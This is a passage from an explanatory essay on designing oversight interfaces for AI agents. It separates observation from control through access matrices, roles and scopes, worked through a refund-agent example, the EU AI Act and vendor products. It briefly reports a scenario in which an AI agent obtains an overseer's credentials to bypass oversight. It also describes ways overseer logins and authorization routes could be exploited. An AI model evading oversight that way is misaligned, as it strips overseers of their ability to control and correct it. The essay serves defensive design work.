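# Separating Observation from Control in Oversight Interfaces for AI Systems

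## Observation, control and permission: the basic ideas

An oversight interface is the software or panel people use to watch an AI system and intervene in it. It may be a web dashboard for a customer-service agent, a tracker that plots the progress of a training run, the console of a computing cluster, or a touchscreen on a factory machine. Most of these interfaces combine observation and control. Observation, or monitoring, means reading the system's state, outputs, logs or settings without changing them. Control, or intervention, means any act that changes what the system does, such as stopping it, approving or correcting its work, instructing it, or reconfiguring it.

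Oversight interfaces often put observation and control on the same screen behind the same login, although many people only need to observe. A compliance officer reviewing last month's decisions, for example, has no need to change new ones. Whether the officer could change them anyway depends on the interface's access control, the rules and checks that determine who may do what.

### The oversight loop

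Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk in what they see, decide whether to act, and then intervene or leave the system alone. An intervention changes the system, and so changes what the overseers see when they next monitor it.

In one worked case, a hospital uses an AI tool that analyzes CT scans of the head, highlights regions that may contain a bleed, and attaches a probability. A radiologist compares the highlighted regions with the images and spots a false alarm. The radiologist judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and rewrites the report it drafted. In a slower, higher-level oversight loop, a clinical safety officer watches a dashboard of trends across many patients, a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients,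 and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Regulators and compliance officers run a further loop based on audits and incident reports.

Authority differs from loop to loop. The radiologist can override or correct the output for one patient. Senior radiologists and safety teams can suspend the tool or order its retraining, and regulators can withdraw its certification. One person may fill several of these roles, as when a radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it.

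Gaube and colleagues also list what each half of the work requires. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Intervention requires that a workable action exists and that the overseer is able to take it, which includes having "authority", their term for having been granted access or permissions. None of the conditions for monitoring requires permission to change anything, which is why the two halves can be separated. The support for the scheme is conceptual. It came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the researchers tried it on four cases that they wrote up themselves (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology). This is decent evidence that people can use the scheme to describe an oversight arrangement, but not that such arrangements reduce harm.

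How a computer stores and checks a permission is a much older subject, and a small example makes it easier to follow.

### A refund agent and nine operations

Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent that answers customers and handles refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to $50 by itself. For larger refunds, it files a request and waits for a person to approve it. Staff follow this activity on a web dashboard.

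Four parties use that dashboard. An auditor, who checks whether the agent treats customers properly, is an observer and may only look. A shift operator may also intervene in running work. An administrator may also change settings and other people's permissions. The agent connects through a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, because it needs to fetch customers' messages and look up the current refund limit.

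The dashboard offers nine operations.

| Operation | Kind | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read status | Observation | Shows whether the agent is running and how many requests are waiting |
| Read conversations | Observation | Shows what customers and the agent wrote |
| Read settings | Observation | Shows the refund limit and the agent's standing instructions |
| Stop | Control | Halts the agent |
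| Resume | Control | Sets a halted agent working again |
| Approve a refund | Control | Releases a payment above the limit |
| Send an instruction | Control | Tells the agent what to do in a particular case |
| Change settings | Control | Alters the refund limit or the standing instructions |
| Change permissions | Control | Alters who may perform any of the nine operations |

The six controls differ greatly in how much power they give. Stop can halt the agent but cannot direct it, so someone who misuses it can do little more than leave customers waiting. Someone who can change the settings can in effect approve refunds, because raising the limit from $50 to $5,000 means that hardly any request waits for a person. Someone who can change permissions can give themselves any of the other controls. A dashboard with a single permission called "control" would not distinguish among them.

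### One click, from browser to server

A customer wants $180 back for a broken lamp. The request appears on the shift operator's screen, and the operator clicks "Approve". The browser sends the shop's server a message containing the operation, the refund's ID number, and a credential. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity or carries permission. Here it is a session token, a long random string that the server issued when the operator logged in.

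The server first authenticates the request, which means establishing who is making it, by looking up the token and finding the operator's account. It then authorizes the request, which means deciding whether the operator may take the requested action. To decide, it checks the operator's role, a named set of permissions that an organization assigns to people or programs. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST, the US standards institute, explains that roles are appealing because an organization attaches permissions to a job once and everyone who takes the job inherits them. NIST also warns that if a role includes more permissions than the job requires, everyone in that role gets the extra permissions.

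The server also checks the token's scope, a label that limits which operations a credential may request. Suppose the operator had logged in on a wall screen in the office, and the shop issues only read-scope tokens to that screen. The server would refuse the click even though the operator's role was the same. In this shop, an approval goes through only if both the role and the scope allow it.

The $180 payment now goes out under the agent's service account, because the operator has no account with the payment company. The payment company's records therefore list a program, and only the dashboard's log connects the payment with the person who approved it.

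The server has to make all of these checks. Designers may hide the "Approve" button from the auditor to keep the screen tidy, but the browser runs on the auditor's own computer and the auditor can alter what it sends, so the server still has to refuse any approval request from the auditor.

Much of the field's vocabulary still comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. They pictured a wall around each thing that needs protection, with one door and a guard at the door. The guard needs to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are. In the shop, the guard is the server code that checks the click.

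### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) puts the information the guard needs in a table, with one row for each party that can act and one column for each thing that needs protection. Lampson called the parties "domains", but later writers mostly call them "subjects" and call the things "objects". Each cell holds the set of rights that one subject has over one object.

The cell M[s,o] contains the set of rights that subject s holds over object o. The server grants a request by s to exercise a right r over o if and only if r ∈ M[s,o]. If the cell is empty, s can do nothing to o.

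The shop has four subjects, and its nine operations act on five objects: the running agent, the conversations, the pending refunds, the settings, and the permission table.

| | Running agent | Conversations | Pending refunds | Settings | Permission table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | read status | read | – | read | – |
| Shift operator | read status, stop, resume, send instruction | read | approve | read | – |
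| Administrator | read status, stop, resume, send instruction | read | approve | read, change | change |
| Agent's service account | – | read | – | read | – |

So M[auditor, settings] = {read}, and the auditor's attempt to change the refund limit fails because "change" is not in that set. The agent has a column because people act on it and a row because it acts on other things. The domains in Lampson's original figure also appear as both rows and columns. The table covers only the nine oversight operations, not the agent's ordinary work of writing replies and filing refund requests.

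A matrix describes permissions at a single moment, so Lampson added rules for changing its cells. A subject with "owner" rights over an object can add any right to that object's column. A subject with "control" over another subject can remove rights from that subject's row. Each right can also carry a copy flag, which lets its holder pass the right on. Lampson made the flag optional because a half-tested program could otherwise give away access to anything it could reach. In the shop, the operator's right to approve refunds has no copy flag, so an operator who leaves early cannot lend it to a colleague and has to ask the administrator.

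Because cells can change, checking one cell is not enough to establish what someone could do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever gain access to the file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of those who have it, whether O'Hara may change who may change the list, and so on. The auditor's cells under "Pending refunds" and "Permission table" are both empty, so the auditor has no route to the refunds through permissions. The administrator can change any cell, whatever it contains now.

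Few systems store the whole table, since most cells in a large system are empty, so they store it in parts. An access control list is a column, stored with the object, that names everyone who may use that object. A capability is an entry from a row, which the subject holds and presents like a ticket. Dashboards commonly use both, with a list of permitted editors on the settings page and scoped tokens held by programs. The choice affects how easy it is to revoke a permission. Deleting a name from a list is easy, but a token may have been copied or passed on, and unless the server keeps track of it, the shop has to wait for it to expire.

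### Principles for keeping the matrix honest

A correct table is of little use if the software around it has security flaws. In 1975 nobody knew how to build a large system without such flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles instead. They meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review. Four of the eight apply directly to the refund dashboard.

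Least privilege is the principle that each person and each program gets only the permissions its task needs. It limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of people and programs that could have caused a problem. For the shop, this means the agent's service account cannot approve refunds. If a customer talks the agent into requesting $900, the request still needs a person's approval. The principle also applies to people with wide powers. NIST asks them to use an ordinary account for ordinary work, and FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the US government's rules for the cloud services it uses, applies this requirement to anyone who holds a security function. An administrator who is reading conversations should use an account that can only read.

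Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this design because its mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and soon complains. If the system instead lists prohibitions and someone forgets one, an unauthorized user can gain access, and normal use may never reveal the mistake. Suppose the shop adds a tenth operation, issuing store credit. With fail-safe defaults, the auditor cannot use it until somebody grants permission, whereas with a list of prohibitions the auditor can use it from the day it ships.

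Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A shift operator whose permissions end with the shift at six may still have the dashboard open at five past, and a click on "Approve" should then fail. In practice, it often succeeds. NIST acknowledges that some systems withdraw access only when the person next opens the object, and tells organizations to find another method wherever they need immediate withdrawal. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege and separation of privilege among the staples of security practice but wrote that complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is one specialist's judgment, but it is worrying for oversight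 interfaces because people and programs can usually reach a dashboard in several ways, such as a web page, a phone app or a connection for other programs, and a check on one does not protect the others.

Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single theft, trick or lapse can open it. The shop could require the shift operator to confirm any new refund limit the administrator enters, so that a thief with only the administrator's password could not raise it. The same rule would have to cover permission changes. Otherwise the thief could create a second account, make it an operator, and use it to confirm the new limit.

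Long before computers, bookkeepers used a related rule called separation of duties, which requires more than one party for a sensitive act, such as a requester and a different approver. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of paying a bill, where a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check. The clerks can swap roles between vouchers, as long as nobody handles two steps of the same one. A supervisor can prepare a voucher when a clerk is absent, but someone else must then approve it.

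The access matrix cannot express a rule that depends on who did what to a particular refund, because its cell for the operator and the pending refunds either contains "approve" for all of them or doesn't contain it at all. Sandhu's solution was to record each voucher's history on the voucher itself, so that the system can compare the name of the person making a request with the names already recorded. The shop needs to do the same with refunds. An operator who instructs the agent to refund a customer must not approve the resulting refund, and the server can enforce this only if the request includes the name of the person who prompted it.

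For cases where programs make the decisions, Sandhu wanted a separate program for each of the three steps and a rule that no one programmer may modify all of them. Some had argued that one program could do all three steps, so long as its programmer did not also operate it. Applied to the shop, Sandhu's rule means that whoever writes the agent's standing instructions should not also maintain the code that holds back refunds above $50.

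The administrator is still a difficult case, because they can grant themselves any right and use it a minute later. NIST recommends that the people who manage permissions not also manage the audit records. In the shop, the auditor's department would keep the log of permission changes, and the administrator could not edit it or switch it off.

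## Which functions to separate, and what separation costs

Separating observation from control takes work, and it means some people will see problems they cannot fix. The main reason to do it anyway is security. If an employee's account can stop, instruct or reconfigure an AI system, anyone who steals the account can too.

### The overseers' login as a target

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analyzed human oversight as a possible target for attackers. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and they used threat modeling, a standard method in information security. The analyst diagrams the system, marks where privileges change, lists what needs protection, and works through how an attacker could reach it.

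The data-flow diagram uses shapes for people and programs and arrows for the data passing between them. The overseers have more connections than anyone else. The AI system sends them its operating data, and they send back interventions, such as a shutdown command or a correction to the model's parameters. The overseers also feed the operating data into a separate oversight IT system, which helps them decide what to do. Users of the AI system can report problems directly to the overseers. Management sends them instructions and receives their reports, and an external advisory board sends them guidelines.

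Dashed lines on the diagram mark privilege boundaries. In ordinary threat modeling, crossing such a line means gaining more rights to write data or run software. Ditz and colleagues added the right to intervene, so that a party with higher privilege can intervene on a party with lower privilege. Their five privilege levels belong to the advisory board (which has no powers inside the system), users, the AI system, overseers, and management.

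Users log in to the AI system, overseers log in to the oversight system, and management has its own access. Ditz and colleagues expect attackers to be especially interested in the overseers' login because overseers need far-reaching privileges to do their job, and they list the overseers' credentials among the assets to protect. An attacker might trick an overseer into giving up a password, or intercept one on a badly secured remote connection. The system would then record the attacker's actions as the overseer's. The paper also considers an AI agent that obtains an overseer's credentials and so bypasses oversight altogether.

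Ditz and colleagues call their threat modeling theoretical and offer the resulting list as a starting point. They did not attack a working system or estimate how often such attacks happen, so their paper is good evidence of where oversight could fail, but not of how likely those failures are.

The paper's diagram also has only one level for overseers, whose login covers both watching and intervening. None of the paper's six general countermeasures, which include encryption and staff training, divides that level. Dividing it goes only slightly beyond the paper. If an overseer's credentials are dangerous because of what they permit, people who only need to watch should have credentials that permit less.

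### Forty controlling accounts or four

A small calculation shows roughly how much the separation could help. Suppose 40 people at the refund shop need to see the dashboard, including auditors, customer-service managers, engineers and lawyers, but only 4 of them need to intervene. Suppose also that each account independently has a 2% chance of being taken over by an attacker in a given year.

If n accounts can control the agent and each independently has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n accounts stay safe.

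- If all 40 people can intervene, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.
- If only 4 can, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

The 2% figure is made up, and assuming that break-ins are independent favors separation. Real break-ins cluster, since one convincing email may fool a dozen colleagues. In the extreme case, the only danger is a flaw in the login server that exposes every account at once, and both arrangements carry the same 2% risk.

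Attackers may also concentrate on the four accounts once they learn which ones matter. That would reduce the advantage, but each of the four would have to face a yearly risk of about 18%, nine times the original figure, before the shop was as exposed as it was with 40 controlling accounts. Four accounts are also much easier to protect well than 40, because the shop can give four people hardware keys and check their logs every week.

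The calculation covers only control. All 40 accounts can read customers' messages under both arrangements, so the chance that a thief gets into at least one account and reads messages stays at 55%.

### When the person who sees the problem cannot act

The case against dividing permissions starts from four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates them as necessary and sufficient, so an overseer who lacks any of the four is not effective.

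The first condition is causal power, the overseer's ability to intervene and reduce the risk. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the situation to recognize the risk and understand what an intervention would do. The third is self-control, which fatigue, drink or a threat from someone else can take away. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

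In the shop with four controlling accounts, 36 people have epistemic access without causal power, so under a strict reading of the definition, none of them is an effective overseer. Ditz and colleagues include the four conditions among the assets an attacker could damage, and give the example of an attack on the overseers' network that keeps them from intervening. An access rule that withholds the "Stop" button also keeps the person at the screen from intervening, so the shop would be giving up one protected asset to defend another.

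The usual reply is that a team can meet the conditions together. Faas and colleagues note that an overseer may intervene by delegating the task to someone else, and Ditz and colleagues describe overseers who stop a system and then call in developers to repair it. An auditor and a shift operator could then be effective together. I think this reply works only if the auditor passes on the relevant knowledge along with the request. An operator who acts on a stranger's request without understanding the problem has causal power but hardly any epistemic access. Insisting on understanding it first delays the intervention.

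European law leans towards letting overseers both observe and control a system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and in force as of 27 July 2026, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand and monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on that output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene or press a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state".

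The article does not clearly require each of those people to hold every power. It uses the plural "natural persons" and qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", which seems to allow a team with divided permissions. It does not address people who watch a system without an oversight assignment, such as the shop's lawyers. But a company that gave its only assigned overseer a read-only screen would struggle to show that it had met the requirement.

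The article requires separation of duties, an old bookkeeping rule, for one kind of system. When a remote biometric identification system matches a face to a name, the organization using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under the law.

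The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not move them automatically. A hospital's scan-reading tool would probably count as high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not.

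### Sixty more actions

When an auditor has to hand a problem to an operator, the damage done in the meantime depends on how fast the system acts. Suppose the refund agent takes 10 actions a minute, and an auditor notices that it is refunding customers who only asked about delivery times. The auditor has no stop button and needs six minutes to find an operator, explain the problem and persuade the operator to act. In that time, the agent takes 60 more actions. If each is a refund at the $50 limit, the shop loses $3,000.

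The real loss would usually be smaller, because most of an agent's actions are messages and lookups. But the number of actions grows in proportion to the agent's speed and the length of the delay. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute would take 600 during the same call, and some agents delete files or change records that are hard to restore.

Six minutes is not a pessimistic guess for a small team. Four operators who each work 40 hours a week can cover 160 of the week's 168 hours, but only with one person on duty at a time and nobody ill or on holiday. The fewer people the shop trusts with control, the more often the one it needs will be unavailable. Restricting control therefore causes both the reduction from 55% to 8% and the six-minute call, so the shop cannot get the reduction without accepting some delay.

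### How people watch and step in

How much this matters in practice depends on what overseers do when they have some power to intervene. The most relevant experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used 16 mock websites. Each contained one dark pattern, a deceptive design such as a consent box that is already ticked. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks by themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, on the other eight.

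The overseers watched a recording of the agent at work. They could pause the recording, and they could skip the task to show that they disagreed with the agent's actions. Letting the recording play counted as approval. They could not correct the agent or give it new instructions, so they had little more than a stop function.

People generally avoided more traps when overseeing the agent than when working alone. The share who avoided the trap rose from 33% to 80% for ticked boxes and other bad default settings, and from 45% to 82% for confusingly worded questions. Tang and colleagues' results table shows an improvement in ten of the 16 tasks, no change in four and a decline in two, although their text says oversight helped in 14. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so one person can change a result by about nine percentage points, and the smaller differences are weak evidence.

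Many overseers avoided traps they never identified. They ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This supports giving observers a stop function, since it suggests that a person can use one well without fully diagnosing the problem.

Some of this success is probably due to the agent, though. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and paused to ask the user about the other five. The human overseers did worst on those five tasks, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%.

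Oversight also had drawbacks. Asked whether they had noticed dark patterns, overseers answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and thirteen said they had to guess why it had made a choice. Because the overseers were watching a recording with fictional customers, a needless stop harmed nobody, and people might hesitate longer before pressing a button that halts a real business.

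How overseers experience the job matters too, because an overseer who stops caring no longer has fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science, who oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, and contribute something meaningful. Workshops with twelve people cannot establish that read-only overseers lose interest, but a job of watching and phoning someone else would seem to offer less of what these participants wanted.

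*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), gives a reason to worry about the operators as well.

Mitchell and colleagues review decades of research on automation and argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose their grasp of the situation and, over time, the skill to take over. A shift operator who hears from the auditors twice a month is at risk of this. People who must approve everything can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve, which is a risk for an operator who clicks through 200 refunds a day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and giving them regular practice. In the shop, auditors could take turns as operators, provided that they lose the permission to intervene when their shift ends.

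None of the studies cited here directly tested divided permissions, where some overseers can intervene and others can only watch and report. A direct test would put the same fault into the same running agent with and without divided permissions, then compare how many harmful actions got through and how often people intervened without good reason. Until someone runs that test, the case for any particular division rests on reasoning like that in the two calculations above.

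### A stop function for observers

One compromise is to let observers stop the agent but not control it in any other way. In the shop's access matrix, the auditor's cell for the running agent would change from {read status} to {read status, stop}. The right to resume, instruct or reconfigure the agent would stay with the operators and administrators.

This prevents most of the actions that would otherwise go through during the handover. An auditor who needs 12 seconds to decide and click lets two more actions through instead of 60. The auditor still has to call an operator, but the agent is idle during the call, so if the operator is slow to answer, customers wait six minutes.

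Most of the security benefit also remains. The 36 observers' accounts can now halt the agent, and if each has a 2% yearly risk of being compromised, there is about a 52% chance that an attacker gets into at least one of them in a year. But none of those accounts can release a payment or raise the refund limit. The yearly chance that an attacker gets into an account that can direct the agent is still about 8%.

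A stop cannot reverse refunds that have already gone out or correct the fault, so someone with wider powers must still be reachable. That person also needs a reason to take the stop seriously, because if they resume the agent without looking into the problem, the stop only delays the damage. The shop could require the operator to read the observer's note and record a reason before resuming. It should not require a second person to confirm the stop, since that would make the phone call necessary again.

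### When stopping does harm

Observers will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Suppose each of the 36 observers does this once a year, and an operator needs 15 minutes each time to check the agent and resume it. The agent would then be idle for nine hours a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often real faults occur and how much damage one can do in six minutes. A shop that could lose up to $3,000 each time might reasonably accept nine hours of slow replies. The operators of a hospital triage system or a payment network might well decide otherwise.

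Malicious stops are harder to handle, because a thief can press the button again as soon as the operator resumes the agent. The shop can record who pressed it and let an administrator suspend that account's right to stop the agent. It could also allow each account only one stop until an operator has reviewed it. A shared limit across all accounts would be a mistake, because an attacker could use it up just before doing something worse.

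Stopping an AI system that acts as a safeguard can amount to making a decision in its place. If a bank halts the AI system that screens payments for fraud, payments are either all held or all let through unchecked. In the second case, a thief with a stop-only account can in effect approve payments. Before giving anyone the ability to stop a system, an organization needs to know what will happen to the work the system was doing.

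Halting can also be dangerous. A robot may be holding a heavy load above someone's head, and an insulin pump that stops leaves the patient without insulin. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that act through robots, points out that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves their state. It distinguishes several interventions that a single "Stop" button would treat as one. A pause suspends the task and keeps its state, while a stop ends the task. A rollback returns the robot to an earlier safe state, which takes deliberate movement because a physical action can't be cancelled like a command. A handover passes the task to a person.

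In one of their examples, a robot is fetching an object in a shared workspace when someone walks into its path. The robot pauses, the system switches to human supervision, and the task resumes once the person has moved away. For machines like this, an observer's button should start a prepared procedure, such as slowing down and lowering the load, rather than simply cut the power. This is also the sensible way to read the AI Act's "safe state". The refund agent should likewise finish its current refund before halting. If it halts after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the customer again when it resumes. Where no safe halt exists, observers are better off with an alarm that reaches an operator immediately. Some machines also have an emergency stop on a separate circuit in case the software fails.

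An organization might prefer to have software press the button. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic watcher in simulation, with the average sensitivity of its detectors set to 60%, and it caught about 61% of the rule violations that arose during a task. Because they chose that sensitivity themselves, the result is weak evidence of how well such a watcher would do in a real workplace. But a watcher with that sensitivity would still leave many violations for people to catch.

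### Why two categories are too few

The stop function does not fit a simple division between people who observe and people who control. Qin and colleagues list five authority modes that a person might have over an agent, and the table applies them to the refund shop.

| Authority mode | What the person may do | In the refund shop | What a thief could do with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirm actions before they happen | Releases every refund, whatever its size | Release any payment the agent requests, or block them all |
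| Approval-on-escalation | Decide high-risk cases only | Decides refunds above $50 | Release large payments |
| Interrupt-enabled | Pause or stop the agent at any time | Halts the agent | Keep customers waiting |
| Takeover-enabled | Assume direct control | Answers customers and files refunds in the agent's place | Choose who receives money |
| Review-only | Inspect the work afterwards | Reads last month's conversations | Read customers' private messages |

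An approver can accept or refuse what the agent proposes, while a person who takes over from the agent decides what to propose. Under separation of duties, one account should not hold both powers over the same refund.

Approval also gives a person less control than it appears to. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that approving a plan, monitoring a stream of actions, intervening and inspecting the result each give a person different information and involve a different delay. Someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. For example, the shift operator who approves "$180 for a broken lamp" may never see which bank account the money goes to. Even someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control"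 if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval.

Configuration is not one of the five modes because, in the design by Qin and colleagues, policy sets the modes. Whoever can edit that policy can turn an approver into a reviewer or remove the need for approval. The shop's refund limit carries the same risk. If someone raises it, the approvers may notice only because fewer requests reach their queue. Configuration therefore needs its own permission, held by fewer people than any other.

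Observation needs dividing too, because an attacker can do harm without changing anything. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where an attacker fools a doctor with a fake message from IT support and logs in remotely. The harm they describe is that the attacker can see patients' retinal scans.

Customers tell a refund agent things they would not want 40 employees to read, and most of those employees need only the agent's status and some totals. If only 10 of them can read conversations, the yearly chance that a thief gets at least one account with that access falls from 55% to about 18%. Access to the settings should also be restricted, because anyone who knows that refunds up to $50 go out without a human check can ask for $49 to avoid review. Passwords and tokens should not appear on any observer's screen, since anyone who can read a working credential can use it.

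## Roles and scopes that enforce the division

Some commercial products already separate watching an agent from reading its conversations. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, does this with five roles, listed in its *Roles in AI Agent Monitoring*. The default role, "power", lets a person create, change and delete charts, dashboards and detectors, which are rules that raise an alarm. "Read_only" lets a person view the same pages but not change them, and "usage" adds the subscription page. Only "admin" and a special role called "ai_monitoring" let a person see an AI agent's inputs, its outputs, and the system prompt that holds its standing instructions.

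A power user can therefore delete the alarm that warns of a surge in refunds but cannot read customers' messages. The refund shop could give most of its 40 dashboard users the read_only role and add the ai_monitoring role for the ten who need to read conversations. Splunk's roles apply to a monitoring product, so they don't determine who may stop or instruct the agent.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can also repair them, for example by restarting a service, so it needs roles that separate observation from control. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes four roles.

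| | Reader | Standard User | Author | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages and request actions | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Create scheduled tasks | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Write response plans | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Approve actions | – | – | – | Yes |
| Change settings, stop the agent | – | – | – | Yes |

Microsoft recommends the Reader role for auditors and compliance teams. Unlike Splunk's read_only role, Reader gives access to the agent's conversations. The split between Standard Users and Administrators resembles the separation of duties in bookkeeping. An engineer asks for a fix, the agent drafts one, and a manager approves it. But Administrators can also send messages, so the roles alone don't stop the same Administrator from both requesting and approving an action.

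Authors have more power than the table shows. A response plan tells the agent how to handle a type of incident. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, each plan runs either in Review mode, where the agent waits for an Administrator, or in Autonomous mode, where it acts immediately. The person editing the plan chooses the mode, and new plans default to Autonomous. So although Authors may not approve restarts, they can apparently write a plan that lets the agent perform them without approval. Microsoft does restrict Standard Users, who cannot pick a mode above the agent's general one when they create a scheduled task through the programming interface.

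Review mode requires approval for changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent can still send emails and post to Teams without approval unless the customer adds rules for those tools.

### A button that does nothing

Azure's web portal sometimes shows people buttons they don't have permission to use. A user with the Reader role may be able to click one, but the server then rejects the request. Microsoft acknowledges that the portal disables such buttons in some places and not in others, and tells customers that the server enforces permissions whatever the screen shows. Consistency matters more on the server than on the screen, because a lapse there would let people do things they shouldn't rather than just waste their time.

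The server can still apply different rules to the same operation depending on the route. An Author cannot connect a code repository through the portal, because the portal's route requires a permission that Authors lack. The same operation succeeds through Azure's general management interface, which checks a different permission. Microsoft describes the split as intentional but "surprising in practice", and advises customers not to rely on the second route. The more permissive route therefore determines what an Author can do.

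An Owner of the cloud subscription that contains the agent who holds only the Author role for the agent is refused the same actions as any other Author. But if an Owner has no role for the agent, the portal offers to make them an Administrator, so a list of the agent's Administrators leaves out Owners who could become one with a click.

Two vulnerability reports show that Microsoft's server has also failed to check authorization. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* describes a live stream that checked whether a visitor's token was valid but not whether the visitor had any right to that customer's agent. People from other organizations could watch the agent's commands, conversations and reasoning, and could see sensitive credentials. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded a missing authorization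 check that let a logged-in attacker gain extra permissions, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. A vendor's description of its roles is good evidence of what the vendor intended, but a customer still has to test whether the server behaves that way.

### OpenClaw's scopes

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines and reach through a web page, a phone or a chat app. Its clients connect to a server called the Gateway, and each connection carries scopes. In OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, the names of all these scopes begin with "operator", even those that only permit reading. The table lists the seven scopes that matter most for oversight, with shortened names.

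| Scope | What it permits | Other scopes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Session read | Reading the conversations this person may see | None |
| Session write | Starting, continuing and stopping one's own work | Session read |
| Read | Reading status, logs and diagnostics for the whole Gateway | Session read |
| Write | Sending messages, invoking tools, relaying commands to connected devices | Read, session read, session write, talk |
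| Approvals | Handling approval requests for running commands and for plugins | None |
| Pairing | Approving, rejecting and removing devices | None |
| Admin | Changing the configuration, installing updates, deciding high-risk approvals | All |

The remaining three cover questions the agent puts to people, voice conversations ("talk"), and the secrets stored in the voice settings.

The write scope does not include approvals, so someone who steals a token with only that scope can tell the agent what to do but cannot approve the commands it asks to run. But one person may hold both the write and approvals scopes, as a maintainer does in OpenClaw's sample configuration.

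No scope grants only the ability to stop sessions. The read scope does not permit stopping a session, and the session write scope lets users stop only their own runs. An organization using these scopes therefore cannot give every observer a stop button without also granting other controls.

An organization can also assign people named roles, each with a ceiling on the scopes its holders may use. Let G be the scopes a connection has received and C the scopes listed in the person's role. Write ↓X for the set X together with every scope that its members include. The scopes the person can actually use are

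E = ↓G ∩ ↓C.

If an employee's laptop has the write scope but the employee's role is "guest", which lists session read and session write, ↓G contains write, read, talk and both session scopes. ↓C contains only the two session scopes, so E does too. If the Gateway compared the labels without first expanding them, "write" would match neither label in the guest role and the employee would be locked out. Under this formula, a role also cannot add anything to the scopes a connection has received.

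The scopes in G come from those someone approved for the device and those the organization granted to the person's verified identity. A connection without an approved device gets no scopes merely by claiming them. The Gateway combines the two sources, applies any narrower limit for that session, and then applies the role's ceiling.

### Three requests through the checks

Suppose the shop ran its refund agent on OpenClaw. An auditor has the read scope, a shift operator has the write scope, and neither has the admin scope.

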